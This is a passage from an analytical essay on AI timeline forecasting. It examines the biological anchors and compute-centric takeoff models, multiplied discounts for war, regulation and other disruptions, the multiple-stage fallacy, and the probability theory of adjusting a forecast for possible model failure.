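| Short horizon (20%) | 3 years | 100x | 2040 | 2029 | 2024 |
| Genome anchor (10%) | 3 years | 1,000x | 2050 | 2033 | 2026 |
| Medium horizon (30%) | 2 years | 1,000x | 2040 | 2033 | 2026 |
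| Long horizon (15%) | 2 years | 10,000x | 2047 | 2038 | 2028 |
| Evolution anchor (10%) | 2 years | 100,000x | 2053 | 2042 | 2030 |

On these figures, the halving time matters most for the chance of transformative AI in the 2020s and 2030s. By 2050 nearly every hypothesis has reached its limit even at Cotra's slow rates, so a higher limit would change the probability for that year, but a faster rate would hardly affect it. The effects of the two assumptions would be less sharply divided between the earlier and later years if progress slowed gradually as it neared the limit.

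At 3x a year, algorithmic progress would already have reached the maximum gain that Cotra allowed for this century under the hypothesis she weighted most. Progress on today's language models may still overstate progress towards a transformative model, which was her original worry. But a modeller who corrected the halving time and left the limits on total gain unchanged would have kept much of the discount without noticing.

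### What newer data did to the forecast

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built on Cotra's model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He added the work that AI does on AI research before it can do everything, which makes the forecast date earlier. In his model, effective compute is the product of software quality, computation per dollar and dollars spent, so an error in any of the three growth rates leads directly to an error in the total. His best guess was that full human-level AI needs 10,000 times more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks. The model predicted full automation of the economy around 2040.

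Crox put newer data from Epoch AI into Davidson's model. Physical training computation had been growing 4 to 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3x, for combined growth of about 12x a year. Davidson had assumed about 2.5x, including about 1.3x for algorithms. The new growth rates moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

Crox's second change relied much more on judgment. He estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, but conceded that this was hard to ground in data. Davidson's model specified how much more effective compute is needed to go from automating a small share of tasks to automating all of them. Working forward from 2.5%, Crox lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. According to *Takeoff speeds update*, another copy of his post, the lower requirement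 alone moves the date to 2032, and both changes together move it to late 2028. Crox's headline date of about 2030 is the mean of three scenarios, in which full automation arrives in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035.

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, and that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current forecasts. Crox's steps support a weaker conclusion, because the new growth rates for hardware, spending and algorithms together account for a little over five of the ten years between 2040 and 2030. The rest depends on Crox's estimate of what AI could already do in 2024.

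Alexander's comparison of total growth also seems to contain a mistake. He says that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to improve 3.6x a year when it improved 10.7x. But elsewhere in the essay, 3.6x is Epoch AI's figure for growth in physical computation, and multiplying it by 3x for algorithms gives roughly 10.7x. Crox's 2.5x is the better figure for what Davidson assumed, and it makes the original error larger.

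### How much of the error came from the shading

A simple calculation separates Cotra's shading from the error already present in her data. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an earlier essay by Alexander, gives the biological anchors report's median requirement as 10^35. The gap is twelve factors of ten, so

years to cross the gap = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute).

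The table changes only the rate of algorithmic progress, using Crox's 2.5x and, for comparison, Alexander's 3.6x. It keeps the original assumption about growth in physical computation.

| Algorithmic progress per year | If the original total was 2.5x | If the original total was 3.6x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x, roughly Cotra's shaded rate | 30.2 years | 21.6 years |
| 1.68x, the image-classifier data without shading | 23.6 years | 18.0 years |
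| 3x, Epoch AI's later estimate | 15.8 years | 13.1 years |

Starting from 2.5x, the low estimate of algorithmic progress adds 14.4 years, and the shading accounts for 6.6 of them, or 46%. Starting from 3.6x, the shading's share is 42%. Both shares overstate its role, because the first increase in a growth rate saves more years than later ones do. Measured on the growth rate itself, on a logarithmic scale, the shading accounts for 31% of the error in this parameter and 18% of the whole gap between 2.5x and 10.7x, so most of the error would have remained if Cotra had used the 16-month figure unadjusted.

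The calculation uses a single requirement instead of Cotra's wide distribution, holds growth constant for decades, and ignores the caps on total gains that would have limited the faster rates in her model. It also assumes that 3x a year is correct. Crox mentions a criticism that Epoch AI's method may confuse running existing models more efficiently with making larger models better, and his conservative scenario uses only 1.5x.

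The larger part of the error came from the choice of task. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold depending on whether the task is easy or hard. Researchers had already found most of the improvements available for matching AlexNet, while many remained for the hardest tasks. Cotra was therefore right that image classifiers were unrepresentative, but wrong to think that progress on them was unusually fast. Her argument that people improve fastest on what they can measure was plausible, but so was the opposite argument that they improve fastest where they have made the least progress so far. Without data to choose between the two, she had a stronger case for a wider range of rates than for a slower rate.

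Algorithms were only part of the problem. Davidson's assumptions imply that physical computation would grow about 1.9x a year, against the 3.6x in Alexander's comparison. Alexander thinks both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computation, but neither allowed for companies lengthening their training runs. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* had already extrapolated the trend in physical computation in 2022. With no algorithmic progress, its projection passed the median anchor around August 2046, a few years before Cotra's median date.

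### Why the range of cases did not cover the error

Alongside her best guess, Cotra published a conservative and an aggressive version of the forecast that she also considered reasonable, each with its own inputs.

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative AI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median date | About 2090 | About 2050 | About 2040 |

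The chance of transformative AI by 2036 varies more than twentyfold across the three cases, but even the aggressive case puts it below 50%, because Cotra set the outer cases at the most extreme medians she found plausible. She attached no probabilities to the three cases. Weighting them equally gives 22% by 2036, hardly more than the best guess, because the conservative case offsets much of the aggressive one. Alexander estimates that the model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's typical median.

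The model's structure added to the problem because, within each case, the requirement had a wide distribution but the growth rates were single paths. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, concluded that the model was overconfident for this reason, and also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed. If the model had drawn the halving time at random from, say, nine months to three and a half years, some runs would have combined fast algorithmic progress with a low requirement, giving early dates some probability without moving the median much. Kokotajlo entered his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030, though Eliezer Yudkowsky later disputed whether the model had contributed anything to that date.

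In 2022, forecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) estimated the chances of various disasters and AI developments. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the forecasters' estimates into Cotra's model and got earlier dates for transformative AI than the forecasters themselves gave. In effect, the forecasters had adjusted the model's output towards later dates, on top of any caution already in their inputs.

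In August 2022, two years after the report, Cotra revised her own forecast in the other direction, moving her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had earlier given 2040 as the most aggressive median she could defend.

### Factors missing from Davidson's model

Davidson's model also has omissions, and Crox lists the direction in which many of them probably shift its results. Two assumptions probably make takeoff too fast. The model lets developers train and deploy an improved AI immediately, although it allows a year for new hardware to enter production. It also assumes that organisations start using AI for a task as soon as it is worthwhile, though Davidson expects adoption to be quick in AI research, where it affects the forecast most. Regulation could slow or stop progress, and Crox's scenarios mostly leave it out. A comment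 on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* quotes Cotra as similarly not modelling "the possibility of exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research". The commenter objected that if regulation delayed AI by twenty years, such a forecast would have omitted one of the most important causes of when AI arrived.

Crox treated shortages of money, energy, chips and data differently, by changing the inputs. He expected them to matter mainly after 2030, but his central scenario slows the growth in physical computation from about 4x a year to 2.5x by 2030. It also slows algorithmic progress from 3x a year to about 2.25x by the early 2030s, in case the supply of good researchers stops growing as fast. Crox called the slowdown in computation "hacky", though it roughly matched companies' announced data centres. Like Cotra, he shaded the input for algorithmic progress downward, but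 he started from a much higher rate and gave the path year by year.

Some omissions could make the forecast either too early or too late. The step from AI that automates 1% of tasks to AI that automates everything might take ten times more effective compute or a trillion times more; Davidson's central value is a million. A factor that the model includes can also hide a large adjustment. One example is the parallelization penalty, the research output lost when many people work at the same time instead of one after another. The review *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* found the five-year delay by making the penalty much larger and keeping Davidson's other best guesses. The delay was shorter with his aggressive settings and longer with his conservative ones, so a modeller cannot work out how much this kind of caution delays the forecast without also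 stating the other inputs.

The main omission pointing to earlier dates was a new way of training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, had appeared in late 2024. Crox thought they might raise algorithmic progress from 3x a year to 10x or more. He said the world might then look most like his aggressive scenario, although that scenario keeps algorithmic progress at 3x.

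## Multiplying in separate discounts for war, regulation and other disruptions

Crox's scenarios mostly leave out regulation, and FutureSearch gave a possible invasion of Taiwan as a reason for delay without saying how likely it was. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders gave a separate probability for each kind of disruption in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which they wrote for an Open Philanthropy contest on the chance of AGI by 2043. The contest defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to be under $25 an hour. This includes physical work, so it is a much higher bar than the automated coder.

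### The ten links

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten things that must all happen and multiplied their probabilities. Each probability assumes that the earlier links have held, following the rule

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Five of the conditions concern technology and industry. The paper assigns a probability of 60% to the invention of suitable algorithms, 40% to a way for AI to learn faster than humans do, 16% to running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker, 60% to cheap and capable robots, and 46% to a massive expansion of chip and power production. These multiply to 1.06%.

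The other five links are disruptions that AI development has to avoid. The table gives the authors' probabilities and converts each into a yearly risk by spreading it evenly over 20 years.

| Disruption | Chance of avoiding it through 2042 | Equivalent risk per year | Probability lost over 3 years | Probability lost over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | 1.8% | 5% | 16% |
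| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| War | 70% | 1.8% | 5% | 16% |
| Pandemic | 90% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Severe depression | 95% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| All five | 38% | 4.8% | 14% | 39% |

Multiplying a forecast by the combined 38% cuts it by a factor of about 2.7, which lowers the paper's own forecast from 1.06% to 0.4%. The paper's conclusion hardly depends on this discount, because even with no disruptions the chance of meeting the bar by 2043 would be only about 1%. The running-cost link alone cuts the forecast by a factor of six. The disruption discount would matter far more if it were applied to a more optimistic model, where it would lower a forecast of 80% by 2043 to 30%.

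### What counts as derailment

In the paper, a disruption counts as derailing AI development if it delays transformative AGI past the end of 2042. A war that sets the industry back a year counts only if that year causes it to miss the deadline. Sanders stressed this in an online discussion of the paper, saying that most wars, pandemics and depressions would not cause so long a delay. The paper estimates the chance of the most severe events, then assumes that a good fraction of them would still leave enough time.

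Each of these three numbers is therefore the product of two probabilities. A 10% risk from pandemics could mean a 20% chance of a severe pandemic and a 50% chance that it would delay AGI past the deadline. The first estimate can draw on centuries of records of pandemics, wars and depressions. Those records provide much less evidence about how long such an event would delay AI, so the second estimate is mostly judgment.

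One reader tried to check the discount for depressions against earlier financial crises, which had left no visible dip in the number of scientific papers and patents, the size of AI models or the strength of chess programs. The reader guessed that one crisis in ten would derail AGI, and thought that the authors' 5% risk from depressions implied something like one in two. Using one in ten instead would cut that risk to 1%.

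The figures for regulation and AI-caused delay rest more on judgment. In the paper, AI-caused delay includes the possibility that a superintelligent but expensive AI would advise people to slow down to avoid a catastrophe, and nothing like that has ever happened. For regulation, a forecaster could count the earlier technologies that governments held back, but the answer would depend on whether AI is more like nuclear power or the internet.

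The authors also adjusted the risks to fit a world on its way to transformative AGI, which they thought would face more risk from regulation, war and engineered pandemics than today's world, and less from natural pandemics. Readers can judge whether each risk should go up or down, but they have little way to check by how much. The authors called their forecasts "rough educated guesses".

### Why one discount cannot serve for near and distant dates

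A 62% chance of derailment over 20 years says little about the next three. If the risk is the same every year, then

chance of no derailment within t years = 0.377^(t/20).

This gives 95% for one year, 86% for three, 61% for ten and 38% for twenty.

The invented model from the first section shows the effect of applying the 20-year figure to a near date. That model had nine equally likely waiting times, from 15 to 54 months, with a median of 28 months. Multiplying all its probabilities by 0.377 lowers the chance of arrival within two years from 33% to 13%. It also lowers the chance that the milestone ever arrives to 38%, so the forecast no longer has a median. Using the yearly rate instead lowers the two-year chance only to 31%, leaves an 88% chance of eventual arrival, and keeps the median at 28 months. Even the yearly calculation makes the discount too large, because it treats every derailment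 as permanent.

A forecaster who uses the yearly rate should apply it to each possible arrival date separately. Multiplying the chance of no disruption before 2035 by the total probability of arrival by 2035 would be a mistake, because it would lower the probability of arrival in 2029 to account for events such as a war in 2033, which would come too late to affect it.

The yearly rate also doesn't account for slack, the time between the date when AGI would arrive without disruptions and the deadline. Suppose that severe disruptions start at a rate of 5% a year and each delays AGI by three years. If AGI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2041, one disruption in the 18 years from 2024 would push it past 2042, and the chance of at least one is 60%. If AGI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2029, it would take five disruptions to miss the same deadline.

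Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast left little slack for delays because they were pessimistic about the technology. They gave the first five links about a 1% chance of all holding by 2043, and if the links did hold, it would probably be only shortly before the deadline. Sanders gave this as a reason their odds of derailment were higher than other people's, and agreed that disruptions would be much less likely to derail an AGI that was easy to build. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 should therefore not apply their 0.377 multiplier to the chance of AGI by 2043.

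However, dividing the risk evenly among the years is a substantial assumption. The chance of a pandemic or depression depends mostly on how many years go by, but governments may regulate AI because it has become powerful, and an AI can only advise a slowdown once it is capable enough for its advice to be taken seriously. The risks of regulation and AI-caused delay might therefore be concentrated in the last year or two before the milestone, whether it comes in 2029 or 2042. If these two kept their full 20-year risks and only war, pandemic and depression were scaled down for the shorter period, the discount for a milestone three years away would be 42% instead of 14%. That is probably too high, since legislatures are slow and a regulation that delays AI by two years would not delay it past 2042.

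### The multiple-stage fallacy

The main objection to the paper predates it. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky criticised breaking an event into many stages, giving each a probability and multiplying them into a small number. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican presidential nominee. Silver named six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By the following March, Trump had passed four. By Silver's numbers, Trump had a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets implied 74%.

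The Alignment Forum's entry on the *multiple stage fallacy* grants that a low probability may have been reasonable in August. The error was more likely in the later stages. Getting through four stages would have shown that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, so Silver should have given him better chances in the last two. Yudkowsky thinks people find it very hard to revise their estimates this way in advance, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than experiencing one.

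The war link in the AGI paper seems to contain the same error. The 30% risk makes sense if the world still depends on Taiwan for its advanced chips. But an earlier link assumes that companies have massively expanded chip production, and a critic pointed out that Taiwan would then probably matter much less. The authors called this a great criticism and said they might have been too attached to today's distribution of factories. Halving the war risk to 15% would raise the combined chance of avoiding all five disruptions from 38% to 46%.

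The same critic found it unclear what the disruption links assume, because if the first five links have already held, transformative AGI exists and nothing can delay it. The authors explained that they meant the chance of derailment in a world that would otherwise reach AGI on time. This definition is coherent, and it allows a pandemic in 2025 to count. But some of the paper's arguments, such as the one about engineered pandemics, assume that AGI already exists in an expensive early form. A single probability therefore has to cover both an early pandemic and an AI-designed one, which belong to different periods.

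Yudkowsky also warned that people forget alternative routes to the same outcome. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought they had avoided this by keeping their steps general enough that none depends on a particular algorithm. But they listed five surprises that could slow AI down and none that could speed it up. The critic suggested an international race like the space race, an expensive superintelligence that finds the missing breakthroughs, and an economic boom that floods AI with investment. If each of these three has a 5% chance of producing the forecast outcome when it would otherwise not happen, the forecast rises from 0.4% to over 14%. If each has a 1% chance, it rises to about 3%.

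The authors replied that it was "very reasonable" to include such scenarios and that doing so gives much higher numbers. The critic's version also has a weakness, as the critic admitted. On the authors' assumptions, most worlds that miss the deadline miss it by decades, and a boom or a race would rarely make up the delay. Still, a discount that counts only bad surprises is one-sided. A war over Taiwan could destroy chip factories, but a war elsewhere, or the fear of one, could lead governments to spend far more on AI.

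The remaining error Yudkowsky described is a reluctance to give probabilities near 0 or 100%. The dialogue *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of someone splitting a proposition with a true probability of 90% into two dozen parts. The parts would need an average probability of 99.6% for their product to be 90%. Someone who cautiously gave each part 95% would get 29% for the whole proposition.

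The effect is smaller with five links, but not negligible. If every disruption risk is really half the estimate, the combined chance of avoiding all five is 64%, not 38%. A forecaster could also lengthen the list by splitting war into Taiwan, Korea and the Persian Gulf and giving each a few per cent. In experiments, people have tended to give a higher total probability to causes that are listed separately. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this as the mirror image of the multiple stage fallacy, because slight overestimates of many alternative causes add up to a large overestimate of the chance that at least one will occur. The two errors are the same here, since a low chance of avoiding all five disruptions is a high chance of suffering at least one.

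Christiano objected to multiplying the discounts at all. He argued that a war, a recession or slow learning would make AGI harder to build but not impossible, so a forecaster should add up their effects and ask whether the total is too large. He compared this to the sum of five normally distributed quantities, which has a 50% chance of being above its average. Multiplying instead gives the chance that all five are above their own averages, which is one in 32.

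Sanders replied that the disruption figures already refer to delay past the deadline, not to the occurrence of a war or a pandemic. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't account for how delays combine with each other or with accelerations, which can move the estimate in either direction. With three years of slack, AGI would still meet the deadline after a two-year delay from a war or a two-year delay from a recession, but not after both. Conversely, a year gained from unexpectedly good algorithms could cancel a year lost to regulation. A model that samples the length of every delay and acceleration and calculates the net delay would handle both cases.

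Christiano came to read the 70% for war as the probability of AGI after thinking about war divided by the probability before. On that reading, the 70% is an output adjustment for one consideration, and a forecaster who makes it should also make similar adjustments for considerations that point to earlier dates. Christiano agreed that disruptions tend to slow technology down more than they speed it up, but added that they also tend to raise very small probabilities, because they make the future less certain.

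Some critics object to calling this method a fallacy. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so a product of correct conditional probabilities is correct however many there are. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) defended multiplying the probabilities of successive stages against Yudkowsky, who had used Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work as an especially bad example. Kaufman noted that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and that this works better than guessing the final rate directly. Yudkowsky had offered only two examples of failure, and the outcome of one is not yet known. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

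The method's success in business offers only weak support for its use here, because a business estimating its sales can measure the rate at every step and correct it the next month, which nobody can do for a derailment by 2043. The label does not refute the paper either. The specific criticisms weaken it more, and the authors accepted two that directly affect the disruption discount. The war risk estimate assumed too much dependence on Taiwan, and the list of disruptions included no good surprises.

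Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged the objection that any product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be low. They asked readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%. A reader who accepts all five disruption figures needs an average of 77% on the other five probabilities to reach 10%. If those five are 90% each, the result is 22%. Such a reader would therefore find 10% hard to exceed only if they shared Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's doubts about the technology.

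### The links since 2023

No disruption has visibly derailed AI development in the more than three years since the paper appeared, which is weak evidence that its risk estimates were too high. At 4.8% a year, the chance of getting through three and a half years without a derailment was 84%. At half that rate it would have been 92%, so the evidence favours the lower rate by only 1.09 to 1. The discount does shrink as fewer years remain. With 16 years left, the paper's yearly rate implies a 46% chance of avoiding all five disruptions, up from 38%.

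Organised support for managing the speed of AI development has grown, which is relevant to the discount for regulation. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the statement Pacing the frontier, signed by more than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies. The statement calls for countries to work together on technical and political ways of controlling how fast frontier AI advances. The signatories asked for the ability to slow development, not for an actual slowdown, so the statement is not itself a derailment. But it fits the idea that pressure for regulation grows as AI becomes more powerful. If that is right, a constant yearly rate understates the risk close to the milestone.

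Progress on the technical steps has probably mattered more. The 16% estimate for running costs was based on needing hardware and software together to improve on 2023 costs, or on the brain's efficiency, by at least five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI later estimated that algorithms for training AI become about three times as efficient each year. If algorithms for running AI improved at a similar rate, they alone would reduce costs by a factor of 100,000 in ten and a half years. The 16% looks low, although it is uncertain whether algorithms can improve that fast for a decade, and the robots still have to be built.

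Faster technical progress also makes disruptions less likely to delay the technology past the deadline, according to the paper's reasoning about slack. If the technology would be ready in 2034 instead of 2042, a war or a depression would have to delay it by more than eight years for it to miss the deadline. Raising the first five probabilities is therefore a reason to raise the last five as well.

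## What probability theory requires of a discount for missing factors

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could simply multiply their forecast by the chance of avoiding each disruption because, under their definition, a disrupted world cannot reach AGI by 2043. Most forecasters who discount a timeline model worry about something vaguer, such as a wrong equation or a factor that nobody thought of. The milestone can still arrive early if the model is wrong, so they also need a forecast for that case.

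### The two numbers behind a discount

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to treat a calculation that may contain a mistake. They were writing about safety reports for particle accelerators, in which physicists had calculated tiny probabilities of destroying the Earth, but the formula is general:

P(event) = P(event | model sound) × P(model sound) + P(event | model unsound) × P(model unsound).

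The bar means "given that". For a timeline model, the event is the milestone arriving by some date. P(event | model sound) is the within-model forecast, because a model's output is calculated as if the model were sound. P(model sound) is the forecaster's trust in the model, and P(model unsound) is 100% minus that. P(event | model unsound) is the fallback forecast, the probability the forecaster would give the event after learning that the model was unsound.

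Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Doubt raises the estimate here because almost any fallback probability, meaning the chance of the catastrophe if the report is flawed, is higher than one in a billion. An estimate close to 100% would fall, since almost any fallback is lower, and an estimate in between could move either way, depending on the fallback.

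If a timeline model has a 10% or 20% chance of failure, the correction can be several percentage points. Ord and colleagues thought it hardly mattered for moderate probabilities, where it might change 10% to 10.001%. But they were considering arguments with perhaps a one in a thousand chance of failure, and few people trust a timeline model that much.

Ord and colleagues count a model as sound if it predicts the relevant features at the required precision, even if it gets other details wrong. A timeline model that is off by four months is sound enough for planning a ten-year research programme, but perhaps not for drafting an emergency law. So a forecaster who says "I trust this model 80%" should also say how large an error would count as failure.

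They also split soundness into three parts:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

In a timeline model, the theory might be that effective compute drives capability, the model is the set of equations and parameter values, and the calculations are the code. Confidence of 90%, 92% and 97% in these gives 80% overall. Separating them is useful because each takes different work to fix. A second programmer who rewrites the code independently can remove most of the 3% doubt about the calculations, but not the doubt about the theory. The 3% is not excessive. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results, though many were rounding or copying errors that may not have changed a conclusion.

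### Recovering the beliefs behind an adjustment

When a forecaster publishes only the figures before and after an adjustment, a reader can rearrange the formula to find the missing belief:

fallback = (adjusted forecast − trust × model's forecast) ÷ (1 − trust).

In August 2026, Halstead lowered a model's probabilities from 70% to 60% for 2030 and from 90% to 80% for 2035. If a forecaster making this adjustment thinks the model has a 20% chance of failing, the model supplies 80% of its original 70 points for 2030, or 56 of the adjusted 60. The other four must come from the cases where the model fails, so the forecaster's probability in those cases must be 20%. For 2035, the model supplies 72 of the 80 points, so the probability if the model fails must be 40%.

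| Trust in the model | Fallback by 2030 | Fallback by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 37% | 57% |
| 80% | 20% | 40% |
| 85% | 3% | 23% |
| 88% | −13% | 7% |
| 90% | −30% | −10% |

The last two rows are impossible, since a probability can't be negative. The highest trust compatible with this adjustment is six in seven, or about 86%, and only if the forecaster thinks the milestone has no chance of arriving by 2030 if the model fails. (The 87% weight given earlier for Halstead's adjustment slightly exceeds this limit because it only approximates the published figures.) Someone who claims 90% trust in the model but takes ten points off has made a mistake, because 10% distrust can lower a 70% forecast by at most seven points.

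Trust has no lower limit, so the same ten-point discount can express very different opinions. At 50% trust, the forecaster thinks poorly of the model but would expect nearly the same dates without it. A forecaster with 85% trust thinks well of the model but would almost rule out this decade if the model failed, and ought to be able to explain why. The 80% row is perhaps the most natural, because its fallback is about a 6% chance in each year from August 2026 to 2035, which is roughly what someone with no reason to favour one year over another might say.

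The calculation magnifies rounding errors. Halstead described the model's figure for 2035 as "nearly" 90%. If it was 88%, the fallback at 80% trust would be 48% instead of 40%.

A reader can also choose the fallback first and solve for the trust in the model. Epoch AI reviewed a model by Davidson that ignores how AI works and treats research since 1956 as a run of failed attempts. It gives transformative AI a 6% chance by 2030 and 11% by 2050. With those fallbacks, lowering 70% to 60% implies 84% trust, and lowering 90% to 80% implies about 88%. These trust levels differ slightly, and transformative AI is a more demanding milestone than an automated coder. Still, one could describe the ten-point discount as roughly a one in seven chance that the history of failure is a better guide than the model.

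Moving every date later by the same amount fails this test. Whatever the fallback is, the adjusted probability can't be lower than the trust in the model multiplied by the model's probability. The invented model from the first section gives an 11% chance of arrival within 18 months. Delaying every date by a year reduces this to zero, which is possible only if trust in the model is also zero. The delay therefore amounts to certainty that the model's dates are exactly a year too early, not doubt about whether the model is sound. This makes sense only for a known bias, such as an omitted step that always takes a year.

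### Two forecasts with stated weights

In Habryka's *AI Timelines*, a written debate with Cotra and Kokotajlo from November 2023, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said both how much to trust a timeline model and which way the forecast should move if the model was wrong. The three were forecasting when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Erdil gave a 50% chance that a model like Davidson's compute-based one captured all or most of what mattered. If it did, Erdil would more or less agree with Cotra. If not, Erdil expected a much longer wait, seeing no other clear path to AGI.

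Erdil also gave a one in three chance that the wait would exceed 75 years. If AI almost certainly arrives sooner than that when the compute model is right, the whole third must come from the other half of the formula, so the fallback must give about a two in three chance of more than 75 years. Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take thirty years after 2030 and not three or three hundred. Erdil answered that the median expressed betting odds based on intuition. The fallback was therefore weakly supported, but the two of them at least knew that they disagreed about what would happen if scaling up computation was not enough, which an estimate of "40 years" alone would have hidden.

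A better argument supported the 50% trust. Erdil had once considered the evolution anchor in Cotra's report a solid upper limit on the computation needed, then noticed that it ignored a selection effect, since only planets where evolution succeeded have anyone to make the estimate, however lucky that success was. The correction turned out not to matter, but Erdil saw no reason to expect the next oversight to be equally harmless.

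Epoch AI's staff used the same formula with more terms when they combined five timeline models. Each person's weight for a model was the chance that its assumptions and method were essentially accurate. Three of them gave Cotra's model weights of 42%, 76% and 83%. The chance of transformative AI by 2050 comes to about 26% with the first person's five weights and about 41% with the third person's, a 15-point difference due entirely to the weights. Epoch AI scaled the weights to add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for all five models being wrong.

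### Whether unknown factors point later

Many forecasters assume that whatever a model has missed will cause delay. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), Alexander argued that doubt about a model should move an estimate back towards what one would have said without it. He was answering a version of the objection that a mistake is as likely to make a forecast too late as too early, so doubt should not move it at all. Suppose an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and that one would have said 50% without the model. Only the model's evidence moved the estimate away from 50%, so a flaw in that evidence moves it back towards 50%. Doubt has no such effect in a case like a lottery with a billion players. One would give each player a one in a billion chance without knowing anything more, so suspecting that someone has rigged the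 draw doesn't change the estimate.

Doubt about a model therefore moves a timeline forecast towards what the forecaster would believe without it, which may be an earlier date. Epoch AI lists Cotra's biological anchors model at 8% by 2030. In October 2022 Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, put the chance at 29% by then for its own definition of AGI. A reader who gave Cotra's model 80% weight and used Metaculus as the fallback should have raised the 8% to 12%.

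Cotra argued for later dates in the debate with Kokotajlo and Erdil. She said that when the question is whether something will take more or less than four years, doubt on any point favours the longer time, because there is "little room for it to push in the other direction". Somebody asked why the same wouldn't hold for twenty years. Cotra thought it might, but she knew of many more big, difficult changes to society that had taken twenty years than had taken four. Her answer provides a base rate to fall back on when the model is in doubt. If one accepts that such changes rarely happen within four years, doubt about a model that gives 50% should lower that figure, though it would not lower a forecast of 2%.

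Another argument is that a milestone with several requirements is late if any one of them is late. Suppose automated coding requires three things that companies develop in parallel, and each is equally likely to be six months early or six months late, independently of the others. The milestone then has a seven in eight chance of being late. Models also tend to leave out steps that have to happen one after another, as the AI Futures Model at first did with retraining.

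If the omissions are alternative routes to the milestone instead of extra requirements, they make it likely to arrive earlier, not later. With three independent routes, each equally likely to be six months early or late, the milestone has a seven in eight chance of being early, because it is late only if all three are. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's forecast in this way, arguing that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, people would probably discover better ones first. Existing methods succeeded sooner than Cotra had forecast, so no such replacement had appeared by 2026, but Alexander judges the reasoning basically right.

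An omitted factor can also make a process stronger than expected. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15. Their model had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Alexander finds only two breaks in AI's trends so far, one around 2010 in the size of training runs and one around 2024 in time horizons, when models began to use more computation while answering. Each made its trend steeper. Two cases are too few for a base rate, but they are evidence against assuming that surprises in this field are mostly delays.

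If a forecaster has no idea whether the missing factors are requirements, routes or something else, the natural response is to widen the distribution and leave its median alone. This still raises the average wait, because a milestone that a model puts 28 months away can't arrive more than 28 months early but can arrive decades late. For example, if the real wait is equally likely to be half as long as predicted, exactly as predicted or twice as long, the median stays at 28 months while the average rises to about 33.

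Erdil raised a difficulty with simply being more uncertain. No distribution over dates expresses pure ignorance, because the forecaster always has to choose a typical timescale. For a technology with no concrete plan behind it, Erdil chose decades. The difficulty affects Alexander's rule, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it 50%. A forecaster who gave 50% to both "by 2030" and "by 2035" would be giving the milestone no chance of arriving in between. The forecaster therefore needs some other basis for the fallback distribution, usually a set of comparable cases, and Alexander grants that people can argue indefinitely about which cases are comparable. Cotra compared AI with big changes to society, while Kokotajlo compared it with exponential trends such as Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors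 on a chip.

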